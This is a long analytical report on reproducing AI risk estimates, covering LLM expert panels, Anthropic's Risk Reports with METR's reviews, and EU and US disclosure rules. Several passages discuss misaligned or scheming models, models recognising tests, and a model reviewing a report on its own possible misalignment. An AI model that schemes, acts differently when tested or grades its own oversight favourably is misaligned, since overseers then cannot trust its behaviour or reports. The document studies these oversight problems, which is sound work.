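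Murray and colleagues draw all the factors from one expert at a time, which preserves correlations across the experts' answers. Outsiders could measure these correlations if SaferAI released the answers. But the factors still vary independently within each expert's draws, and correlations between opinions don't show how criminals respond to profit. To learn that, researchers would need several years of data on attempts, successes and losses, including the failed attempts that attackers and victims rarely report.

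Multiplying the steps' probabilities requires the probability of each step given that all the earlier ones have succeeded, but SaferAI asked experts to assume only that the previous one had. Murray and colleagues argue that this makes no difference because an attack fails if any step fails, but that follows only if success at one step implies success at every earlier step. Suppose steps A and C always succeed or fail together, each half the time, and step B is an independent coin toss. All three succeed 25% of the time. An expert who judges C knowing only that B succeeded would correctly say 50%, and the product would be 12.5%. The exact questionnaire would show whether the experts knew to assume that all the earlier steps had succeeded.

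## Repeating expert panels with language models

A second human panel for SaferAI's ransomware scenario would cost about $10,000 and take eight weeks. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) asked five instances of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 the same questions and got answers within eleven minutes for $11. At that price almost anyone could repeat an elicitation, and supporters of LLM panels argue that this makes risk estimates reproducible. Whether it does depends on how much the answers vary between runs and how they compare with human answers and known values.

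### Fifty simulated experts in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Some of its claims concern the future, such as the claim that a company's executives would switch off a profitable AI system within a day if it proved dangerous. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, proposed using an LLM panel to estimate how likely such claims are to be true. Outsiders can repeat the panel's process by rerunning its script, which they can't do with a developer's private judgement.

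The script is public. It runs 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in 40 roles such as macroeconomist or regulatory policy analyst. Each instance gives a probability, receives a summary of the round and answers again, until the standard deviation of the answers falls below 10 percentage points or five rounds have passed. The script then averages the answers, weighting each instance by one divided by the standard deviation of its own answers across the rounds. This gives more weight to instances whose answers change little, whether or not they are right. An instance that never changed its answer would have infinite weight unless the code prevents it.

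The panel was better calibrated than human forecasters on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. Barrett and colleagues then ran the panel ten times on eight doubts about a safety case for cyber misuse. The average probability ranged from 19% to 73% across the doubts, with a standard deviation between runs of 4 to 7 points. They call this consistent, but with a standard deviation of 7 points, two runs on the same doubt would differ by about 8 points on average.

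That is a lot of variation for a panel of 50. If the answers were independent and had a standard deviation of 10 points, their average should vary by only about 1.4 points between runs (10/√50). Perhaps the feedback moves the whole panel toward a different answer each time, or a few very steady instances get most of the weight. Either way, the panel probably contains far fewer than 50 independent opinions.

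The variation also matters for the intended use. Barrett and colleagues calculate that a fragment of a safety case with seven independent components needs 99.3% confidence in each to reach 95% overall. With 95% confidence in each, overall confidence is 70%. The panel's answers may vary less near 100%, but they would have to be far more consistent than in these tests to distinguish 95% from 99.3%.

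### The Scalable Delphi protocol

Lorenz and Fritz use a smaller panel and follow a human Delphi study more closely. Language models fill every role, including the facilitator's:

1. The organisers describe the quantity and supply the evidence that human experts would receive.
2. Five instances with different roles each give an estimate, a range and a rationale. The cyber panel has a defensive security specialist, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a threat intelligence analyst and a compliance officer.
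3. Another instance, the mediator, summarises the spread of the answers and the main arguments for higher and lower values, without attributing views to anyone or recommending a number.
4. Each panellist receives the summary and confirms or revises its estimate.
5. The organisers take the mean of the last round.

The organisers can also choose whether the models see their earlier answers. If every question starts in a fresh session, earlier answers can't influence later ones the way a human expert's would, but answers to related questions may be inconsistent.

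### Predicting benchmark scores

Nobody knows the true values of the quantities these panels are meant to estimate, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panels on quantities with known values, which served much the same purpose as Cooke's seed questions. They used the scores of AI agents (language models that can run commands) on three cybersecurity benchmarks: BountyBench, Cybench and CyberGym. They removed one score at a time and asked the panel to estimate it from the others.

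For the two frontier models, GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between estimated and measured scores ranges from 0.91 to 0.98 in the current version of the paper. It ranged from 0.87 to 0.95 in the first version, from February 2026, which covered fewer agents. The average error on Cybench was also small, at 4.5 points for GPT-5.1 and 4.9 for Opus. Correlation alone wouldn't show this, because estimates that were all half the measured scores would still correlate perfectly.

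On Cybench and CyberGym, the panels were compared with a very weak baseline, which estimated each missing score as the mean of the others. If n scores add up to S, that mean is (S − x)/(n − 1), which falls as the missing score x rises, so its correlation with the true scores is always −1. The comparison on BountyBench was fairer, because the average for each type of task already gave a correlation of 0.79.

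The panels did worse when Lorenz and Fritz withheld the names and descriptions of the agents and the benchmark. In the first version, the correlation on Cybench dropped from above 0.85 to about zero or below, and on CyberGym from above 0.94 to between 0.5 and 0.7. On BountyBench, where the remaining scores show a pattern, it fell only from above 0.92 to about 0.82. Lorenz and Fritz take this as evidence that the panels use the information they receive.

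The descriptions supplied with the model names are in the paper's appendix, and several of those for Cybench contain hints about the score that the panel had to estimate. The description of Llama 3 70B Chat, which scored 5%, includes the phrase "limited autonomous exploitation capability", and the one for Mixtral, which scored 7.5%, includes "modest unguided success". Part of the improvement on Cybench may therefore come from these hints, and repeating the test with names alone would show how much.

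The stated ranges failed more clearly, containing the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. The lower figure is close to that of Expert B in the example of Cooke's weights, whose ranges contained four of ten true answers. A risk model that used these ranges as its input distributions would understate the uncertainty of its result, even if the central estimates were accurate.

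Estimating a missing score in a table is also easier than most of the real task. It draws on knowledge of AI models, while a cyber risk model also needs estimates of how many criminals there are and how they behave. For those quantities, a language model's estimates can only be compared with those of human experts.

### Three human studies repeated

Lorenz and Fritz needed the briefing and each expert's estimates to repeat a human elicitation, and they note that few studies release both. They used three studies: SaferAI's pilot, its larger ransomware study, and a 2019 study of melting ice sheets by Bamber, Cooke and colleagues. For the ransomware study, they had the experts' worksheets from both rounds. Fritz co-authored that study, so it is unclear whether an unconnected researcher could have obtained the worksheets.

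In the pilot, two human panels estimated how likely attackers were to succeed at one step with the help of increasingly capable AI. Their estimates differed by 16.6 points on average. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from Panel A's by 5.0 points, so Lorenz and Fritz report that the model was closer to a human panel than the human panels were to each other. But GPT-5.1 must also have differed from Panel B by at least 11.6 points. Opus differed from Panel A by 12.8 points, and its estimates were mostly higher than Panel A's, while Panel B's were mostly lower. The result reflects the disagreement between the human panels as much as the quality of the language models.

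The ice-sheet experts had estimated how much melting would raise sea levels by 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300. For 2050 with strong warming, both LLM panels gave medians of about 65 millimetres, compared with 120 for the experts. For 2300, the two LLM medians differed by a factor of 2.6. Lorenz and Fritz then added measurements made after 2018 to the GPT-5.1 panel's briefing, which lowered its medians by 11% to 28%. Human experts would have found it hard to forget their first answers before giving new ones. But the exercise can't show whether the medians fell by the right amount, and Lorenz and Fritz don't claim that they did.

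In the ransomware study, the LLM panels were close to the human experts on probabilities but not always on counts. These are the final medians for an AI system that can solve even the hardest benchmark task:

| | Baseline without AI | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 27 | 175 | 30 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 310 | 900 | 400 |
| Product | 2,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 | 12,000 |

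Multiplying medians gives only a rough guide, but an analyst who switched from GPT-5.1 to Opus and changed nothing else would estimate about 19 times as many attacks.

The rationales don't explain this gap. Both panels cited the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement and a saturated market, but gave very different estimates. Lorenz and Fritz had a language model label 1,862 human and LLM rationales for 11 kinds of reasoning. The labels explained less than 2% of the variation in the estimates beyond what the panel and the quantity being estimated already explained.

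### An ambiguous question about ransoms

The rationales did reveal the problem with one quantity in the ransomware study. Both LLM panels' estimates of the average ransom with AI were far below the human estimates, and at first below the baseline without AI. The worksheet listed an average payment of $550,000 and a 30% chance that a victim pays, but panellists had to estimate the mean ransom across all successful attacks. A panellist could therefore start from $550,000, the average among victims who pay, or from about $165,000, the average across all victims, including those who pay nothing (0.30 × $550,000).

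The human panel used the first figure, while four of the five instances in each LLM panel started from the second. The second fits the literal wording better, but the first is the correct input because SaferAI's model later multiplies the ransom by the chance of payment. An answer of $165,000 would therefore count the 30% twice. At the baseline, that would cut the expected ransom to about $50,000 and the total damage per attack from $815,000 to about $700,000.

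Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question to make clear that it meant the ransom when a victim pays, and ran both panels again. The table gives the first-round medians in thousands of dollars, for five levels of AI capability:

| Panel | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, original question | 180 | 190 | 205 | 210 | 220 |
| GPT-5.1, reworded | 575 | 600 | 625 | 650 | 700 |
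| Opus 4.1, original question | 175 | 220 | 320 | 450 | 575 |
| Opus 4.1, reworded | 575 | 600 | 680 | 820 | 1,000 |
| Human experts, original question | 550 | 550 | 578 | 632 | 750 |

With the new wording, GPT-5.1's medians were within 9% of the human ones at every level. Opus's medians started close to the human ones and ended a third higher, apparently because its instances predicted greater effects from highly capable AI. The ambiguity in the original wording had partly hidden this difference. Opus's original medians started far too low and rose very steeply, so at the highest level they appeared to agree moderately with the human experts, at 23% below the human median.

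Published rationales alone would have exposed the mistake in only one of the panels, where one GPT-5.1 instance wrote out the multiplication in its rationale. The Opus rationales mentioned only modest increases, and the $165,000 appeared in the reasoning traces, the working text a model produces before its answer.

The second round made the Opus panel's answers worse. One instance had started from $550,000 and estimated $575,000 for the lowest level. The mediator's summary described this estimate as notably higher than the rest, and the instance cut it to $275,000. The corresponding GPT-5.1 instance kept its figure and correctly suggested that the others had mixed the size of the ransom with the chance of payment. Feedback in a Delphi study is supposed to correct misunderstandings, but here it nearly removed the only answer usable in SaferAI's model.

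Before recruiting human experts, organisers could run an LLM panel for $11, read the traces and fix any question that the instances interpret in two ways. This may be the best argument for LLM panels so far, and it doesn't depend on trusting their numbers.

### SaferAI's own simulated experts

Murray and colleagues had already compared human and simulated experts on the same ransomware scenario. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in five roles and ran only one round, because a second hadn't noticeably improved the estimates in early trials. For probabilities, the simulated experts were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never more than 15% away. For quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage, their estimates were often lower, by up to 70%. They therefore estimated a much smaller total increase in risk than the human experts did, in some comparisons by more than a factor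 of ten.

An answer of $165,000 instead of $550,000 is also 70% too low. This may be a coincidence, but anyone investigating the gap should check whether the simulated experts misread the ransom question too.

The simulated experts disagreed less than the human experts did. The human experts' distributions of total risk developed longer tails as the imagined AI became more capable, while the simulated experts' distributions showed no clear pattern. Murray and colleagues suggest that the five roles may have been too similar.

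The simulated estimates were also contradictory, because the estimated risk sometimes fell when the task got harder, even though an AI system that could solve a harder task was more capable and could also solve all the easier ones. The language model may have based its estimates on how relevant each task was to the attack, without accounting for the easier ones, or SaferAI may have ranked the tasks in the wrong order.

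SaferAI's conclusion that simulated experts resemble its more conservative human experts doesn't hold for language models in general. Opus 4.1, from the same company as Sonnet 4.5, estimated almost six times as many criminal groups as the human panel did. Sonnet supplied all the estimates of AI's effect in eight of SaferAI's nine scenarios, so a different model might have changed those results substantially.

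### Running the same panel again

A language model produces text by repeatedly drawing the next word or part of a word from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws less likely ones. At zero, instances give nearly identical answers, which makes the result repeatable, but a panel is meant to gather different opinions. Barrett and colleagues chose a temperature of 1.5 to get more varied opinions, and found the answers useless at 2. The randomness that varies the opinions also makes the panel's result change between runs. Organisers can publish the average and spread of many runs, as Barrett and colleagues did. Lorenz and Fritz varied the evidence, the roles and the models, but do not appear to report repeated runs of an identical panel.

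The choice of model mattered more than the choice of roles. In the first round of the ransomware study, answers differed by 2.4 points per question between roles on the same model, and by 4.8 points between models given the same role. After feedback, the difference between roles shrank to 0.5 points, while the difference between models was still 4.4. In the pilot, replacing the specialists with five identical "superforecasters" changed the result by only 2 to 3 points. A panel run on one model can therefore look almost unanimous in the final round even when a panel on another model would give a different answer. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and the disagreement between models.

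Most panels so far have used models that run only on a company's servers. The company can withdraw a model, or change it while keeping the name, and the original prompts then go to what is in effect a new panel. That is re-elicitation, and if the answers differ, nobody can tell whether the first team made a mistake or the model changed. Outsiders can still rerun the calculation if the first team saved every answer. A complete log would contain:

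- the dated version of each model, the provider and the time of each request;
- the temperature, any limit on reasoning and any random seed;
- the full prompts, including roles, evidence and the mediator's instructions;
- every answer by round and instance, with its rationale and, where the provider releases it, its reasoning trace;
- the mediator's summaries;
- failed answers and abandoned runs;
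- the code that combines the answers.

Teams are most likely to leave out the abandoned runs. Lorenz and Fritz spent about $530 on the runs they report and about $1,200 in total, including preliminary and discarded runs. Trying things out is normal, and they deserve credit for giving both figures. But at $11 a panel, a less careful team could keep changing the prompt until the answer matched the human panel's, or the one its employer wanted. Readers can detect this only if the team logs every attempt or registers its prompt in advance.

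### Answers in the training data

The test would be invalid if the models had memorised the scores. The BountyBench and CyberGym results appeared after the training data of GPT-5.1 and Opus ended, but the first Cybench results appeared before. Lorenz and Fritz therefore asked both models to state each Cybench score from memory, without any other scores or descriptions. The average error was 18.9 points for GPT-5.1, about four times its error in the normal test, and 13.4 points for Opus, about three times its error.

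This doesn't rule out that a table of related scores helps a model recall the missing one. A second check, on agents whose results came out after each model's training data ended, is more convincing. The error rose only slightly, from 4.5 to 5.3 points for GPT-5.1 and from 4.9 to 6.7 for Opus, and the rise could be chance. These groups contained only 11 and 8 agents, respectively.

The ice-sheet study was public long before either model was trained, so its results may have been in their training data, although the models' medians for 2050 were only about half the experts'. The ransomware study came out too late to be in either model's training data. But newer models may have been trained on it and on the human medians that Lorenz and Fritz published, so every released study gradually stops being a fair test. Keeping copies of older models is the safest way to keep such tests possible.

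### AI systems estimating the risk of AI

In these studies, language models often estimate the abilities of other language models, and sometimes their own. Opus 4.1 is among the agents on Cybench and CyberGym, so the Opus panel had to estimate its own scores. This is harmless when the answer is known. It is more troubling in a safety case, where GPT-4o-mini put the chance that a model would scheme and bypass fine-tuning at 19%, while its estimates for the other seven doubts were all above 60%. That may be a sensible judgement, or training may have made the model reluctant to describe AI systems as deceptive. Readers can't tell which from the estimate alone, and ten more runs wouldn't help because they would repeat any such bias.

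The circularity can affect several stages of one assessment. SaferAI used language models to help rank the BountyBench tasks by difficulty and then to estimate the risk at each rank. Lorenz and Fritz used models as panellists, mediator and judge of the rationales, and acknowledge that the judge came from the same model family as one of the panels. If the models misjudge what makes hacking hard in the same way, the results of these stages will be consistent but wrong.

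Language models also learn from what people have written about AI risk, including earlier estimates. The 10% estimate of existential risk from AI that Kauk obtained from language models may therefore partly repeat published surveys and forecasts. If so, treating it as independent support for those surveys would count the same opinions twice.

An LLM panel can still have some value, since human experts on AI risk also read one another's estimates and may work for the companies they assess. But analysts can recruit people with different employers and experience, while most of the simulated experts in these studies were based on models from two companies. Using models from more developers would help a little, though less than using measured outcomes, such as the results of uplift studies.

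### What open-weight models add

Anyone can download an open-weight model and keep it, so its developer can't change or withdraw that copy. With the same software, hardware, settings and random seed, an outsider could repeat the panel almost exactly years later. Outsiders could also see the reasoning traces, which some companies hide.

These models seem to cost little accuracy. Lorenz and Fritz repeated the benchmark test with three of them and published Brier scores, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and an outcome of 0 or 1. If the measured success rate is q and the estimate is e, the score is q(1 − q) + (e − q)². The first term is the same for every model and makes up most of the total, so the scores look more alike than the estimates are. Subtracting it with the help of the published benchmark results and taking the square root gives a typical error in percentage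 points:

| Model | BountyBench | Cybench | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| Opus 4.1 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| GLM-5 (open) | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open) | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (open) | 9 | 17 | 10 |

GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 were about as accurate as the closed models, but their developers released them after all three benchmarks had come out, so their training data may have included some of the answers. Llama 4 Maverick's training data ended in August 2024, before BountyBench and CyberGym appeared, and it did only slightly worse on those two. Its errors on Cybench were nearly three times as large as GPT-5.1's.

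A team could therefore run its main panel on the best closed model and a second one on an open-weight model, and publish both sets of results. If the closed model became unavailable, outsiders could still rerun the second panel. Comparing the two published sets of results would also help them judge how much the main panel's results depended on the closed model.

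## Developers' risk reports and what the law makes them publish

The companies that build the most capable AI systems also assess the risks of their own models. They have evidence that no outside panel could collect, such as test results for unreleased systems, and they mostly decide for themselves how much of it to publish. Anthropic promises a company-wide Risk Report every three to six months as part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its plan for managing catastrophic risks. It published the first report in February 2026 and the second in August.

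### Words in place of probabilities

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August rates risks in words such as "low". It covers misaligned models (those with aims their developers did not intend), the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic also raised its rating for chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low but not negligible".

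Anthropic's argument about misalignment resembles the chain of steps in a PRA. It consists of eight claims, and Anthropic rates the likelihood of most of them in words. For example, it says that a model is "very unlikely" to have a severe, hidden form of misalignment that affects its behaviour generally, and that Anthropic's safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model did. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post that reconstructs the argument, notes that Anthropic treats the other two threats less formally.

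To combine such claims, a reader has to turn the words into numbers. US intelligence agencies use "very unlikely" for 5% to 20% and "likely" for 55% to 80%. On that scale, the chance that a model is misaligned in this way and the safeguards would fail is between 1% and 9%, before allowing for the chance that the model never attempts anything catastrophic. A reader who instead takes "very unlikely" to mean one in a thousand gets 0.02% to 0.045%. Two readers could therefore accept every claim in the argument and still reach estimates that differ by a factor of 50 to 200.

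The "very unlikely" rests on four supporting claims, two worded as "unlikely" and two as "somewhat unlikely". Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to strong evidence, but only if they are at least partly independent. Suppose the odds of misalignment start out even, and each piece of evidence cuts them to a third. Four independent pieces bring the probability down to 1.2%. If all four depend on the same observation, they count as one piece, and the probability is still 25%. One limitation Anthropic lists is that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which could weaken several of the four claims at once.

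The evidence on biological weapons is easier to follow because it includes counts. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that Anthropic found that filters against conversations about such weapons had been off for eleven months on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers. About 50,000 contractors had produced nearly 133 million exchanges there. Anthropic used another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to screen all of them, and it flagged 1,197. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own staff and 378 from safety tests. Reviewers read the remaining 62, along with a sample of 30 tests, and found no clearly malicious use.

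An outsider can see how 133 million exchanges were narrowed to 62 and where that process could have failed. Reading the 62 can't reveal a malicious conversation that the screening missed. If the screening catches nine in ten malicious conversations and there were two, the chance that it missed both is 1%. If it catches one in ten and there were 28, the chance that it missed them all is about 5%. The outsider therefore needs to know the miss rate. Even with the miss rate, no formula converts the counts into "low but not negligible". Anthropic reasoned that one such failure made other undiscovered ones more likely, which is sensible but is a judgement about what Anthropic itself has failed to notice.

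The definitions also changed between the two reports. The threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers, and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic concluded in August that its models did not meet the new threshold but might give relevant attackers significant uplift, which means they might have met the old threshold.

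### Redactions and the people who saw behind them

Anthropic (2025) said it removed text from the public version of a pilot report on sabotage by its models because some passages would have increased the risk of misuse and others would have revealed commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. It showed all the removed text to an internal review team and to METR, the organisation behind the time-horizon measurements, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. For a later sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) again saw the full text and assessed the redactions against four criteria. The public version omitted five passages, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

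Anthropic's public Risk Reports also leave out material. Anthropic redacted a whole appendix from the public version of the February report, and the public text of the August report omits the details of an incident. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic's policy now requires public reports to disclose their redactions, so readers should know where material is missing.

Anthropic rarely has to let outsiders check a report. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the policy requires an independent review only if a model is "highly capable", a very high bar, and Anthropic itself considers the report "significantly redacted". In April 2026, Anthropic also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, the power to request a review and approve the reviewers. The Trust did not request one for the August report. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic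 Risk Report* that the Trust should request one next time at the latest.

One reviewer was an instance of the AI model Claude Mythos 5, which read the section on misalignment before publication and could consult many of the company's internal messages, confidential documents and source code. It finished in 24 minutes. It called the section honest and found no statement it thought the writers knew to be false, but it said one passage was more reassuring than the facts supported, because a mechanism for excluding data had repeatedly failed.

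Anthropic deserves credit for publishing that criticism, but the reviewer, Mythos 5, was one of the main models the section assessed. If it had been misaligned in the way the section considers very unlikely, its review would have been worth little. LLM panels in safety cases are circular in the same way, although those models seldom have access to a company's private files.

### A sound conclusion from poor evidence

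METR, a nonprofit that takes no payment for its evaluations, has reviewed parts of both Risk Reports. METR (2026) first examined Anthropic's February argument that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The argument relied partly on a survey of people who used the model. METR considered the survey weak evidence because it had a small sample and coarse answer options, and because earlier research had shown that people answer such questions badly. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

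METR agreed with the report's conclusion of "very low" risk, but it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It also considered other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. Readers told only that METR agreed would not have known that the published argument did not support the conclusion. METR avoided this by publishing its original review beside an updated one, which anticipated Anthropic's corrections.

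Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had narrower access for the next review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked solely from the internal version of the August report, so they could not compare its statements with the underlying data, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Jurkovic had earlier co-written the AI 2027 timelines forecast. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

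METR got much more access to review the section on automated research. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, where they interviewed employees and had data on training, computing power and unreleased models. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had said in August that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

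### A doubling that outsiders can't recalculate

METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true factor could be between 1.3 and 3. Anthropic's index of benchmark results gave 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, also with great uncertainty. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR considered these answers very weak evidence.

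The threshold in Anthropic's policy concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace of progress. If the pace has risen from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace would have been 1.2 without AI. The total pace has then doubled, but AI has multiplied it by only about 1.7 (2/1.2). With these central estimates, whether Anthropic has met the threshold depends on whether it refers to the total pace or to AI's contribution. Under either reading, the range from 1.3 to 3 includes values that would meet the threshold and values that would not.

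Outsiders can't repeat the calculation because some of the most informative data points are unreleased models. Anthropic had published a factor of 1.7 with an earlier model, Haiku 5.5, and METR attributed its higher figure to newer internal models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump.

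Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR had hoped to let the public judge the evidence, but acknowledged that it had failed. As a partial remedy, it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German repost of METR's summary. Readers can see from the table what kind of evidence is missing, but not whether they would interpret it as METR did. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine the evidence, so a second team with the same files might have reached a noticeably different number.

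On 10 November, five days after METR's review, Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's explanation that it had relied on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. On 9 November, in the document accompanying Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that this model had probably not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

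US law makes companies liable for misleading statements in a prospectus, so the share sale may have led Anthropic to disclose the determination sooner than any AI law would have. But Anthropic had already promised a report on where it stood and might have disclosed the result anyway. Neither the filing's wording nor METR's public review gives outsiders the data to check the result.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

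OpenAI publishes its main risk findings in a system card, a report that accompanies each major model launch. Google DeepMind uses model cards and separate safety reports. Both companies sort models by capability. OpenAI's safety framework has a "High" level, for models that could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and a "Critical" level, for models that could create new ones. Google DeepMind defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a greater risk of severe harm without extra safeguards.

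These levels measure capability, not the probability of harm. Risk also depends on safeguards, which can keep it small even for a model at a high level, and on the number of users, which can make even modest uplift from a model below that level dangerous. Turning a capability level into a risk estimate requires estimates of the number of attackers, their attempts and the damage, as SaferAI made for ransomware. The cards contain many test results, and an outsider can repeat a public benchmark on a released model. This checks one input to a risk estimate, but outsiders can't reproduce the estimate itself because the cards don't contain one.

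METR has had some access to both companies. In a progress report, METR (2025) notes that it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before the model's release in November 2025. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. A common assessment makes companies easier to compare than their separate reports do, because one team asks all of them about the same risk over the same period. But this was a pilot covering one month, and participation was voluntary.

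David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in autumn 2026 and criticised the whole industry as careless. He argued in his resignation essay, which thezvi quotes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, that reformers need to look beyond specific rules and laws to the companies' culture. His view deserves attention because he knew how the reports were produced. It also suggests that better documentation has limits, since a company can describe a danger accurately and release the model anyway.

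These documents also go out of date quickly. Robinson led the work on the card for OpenAI's Astra model, which came out in September. By late November, OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 with a new card, as thezvi mentions in *AI #196*. A reviewer who spent eleven weeks on one card, as METR did on Anthropic's data, might finish after the next card was out.

### What the EU Code asks for

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. They can follow the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it.

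Signatories must model each systemic risk, starting from scenarios of how it could cause harm, and then estimate the probability and severity of that harm. This is close to the definition of a PRA, but the Code allows the estimate to be quantitative, partly quantitative or purely verbal, and gives "moderate" as an example of an acceptable rating. Anthropic's "low" would therefore meet the format requirement. The Code also calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on what they are.

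A developer's fullest disclosure is the Model Report it must give the regulator, the EU's AI Office. The report contains the developer's risk estimates, risk modelling results, assumptions and uncertainties, and test results. For each relevant test, it must also include at least five random samples of what the testers entered and what the model produced, and the AI Office can ask for more. The samples let the AI Office see whether a test measured what the developer thought it did, but five are too few to check the score. If a model fails a test 10% of the time, five random samples will include no failure 59% of the time.

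Developers need to publish only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards if published. The Code calls for high-level descriptions of the results, so a developer could comply without publishing any of the linked answers, weights or distributions that a re-analysis needs.

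### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, covers catastrophic risks. It defines these as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A PRA could estimate the probability of such an incident, but the law doesn't require one.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. It sends the state's Office of Emergency Services separate summaries of the risk from its internal use of models, normally every three months. Those summaries are exempt from public-records requests. The exemption matters because companies often use their strongest models internally for months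 before release, or never release them. For example, as of August, Anthropic had no plans to release an internal model it called Model 2.

Developers can redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Keeping the text may prove the most useful requirement for later checks, because a court or regulator could compare an old estimate with what happened. But the requirement may not cover the spreadsheets and code behind the published documents.

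New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and, after amendments, closely follows California's SB 53. An earlier version, which the legislature passed in June 2025, would have required developers to keep enough detail about their tests for third parties to replicate the procedure. That requirement came closer to a reproducibility rule than anything in SB 53, though it covered tests of the AI model and not the calculation of risk.

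| Rules | What the public gets | What the regulator gets | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Summaries, where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | Full framework and Model Report, with estimates and test results; more on request | Outside evaluators test models, with some exceptions; their reports go to the AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Framework; summaries of assessments for new models | Summaries of risk from internal use; reports of serious incidents | No audit, but developers disclose the role of outside evaluators |
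| New York's RAISE Act | Framework and reports on new models, much as in California | Incident reports, generally within 72 hours | No audit |

Illinois's SB 315 goes further by providing for audits from 2028. An auditor can, for example, compare a claim with the internal records behind it, which a reader of summaries can't do. The auditor could check whether the developer followed its own framework, or whether its risk estimate is sound. A developer whose framework calls for a rating of "low", "medium" or "high" could pass the first kind of audit with a rating that nobody can reproduce.

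None of the rules in the table specifically requires a developer to release individual experts' estimates or the code of a risk model. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents, and it can inspect an AI model's source code when it evaluates the model. That code would not show how somebody arrived at a risk estimate, so the Commission would have to request the working papers as documents.

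### Enforcement so far

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models in August 2026 and can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties per violation. It is unconfirmed whether any regulator has used such powers to obtain the evidence behind a risk estimate.

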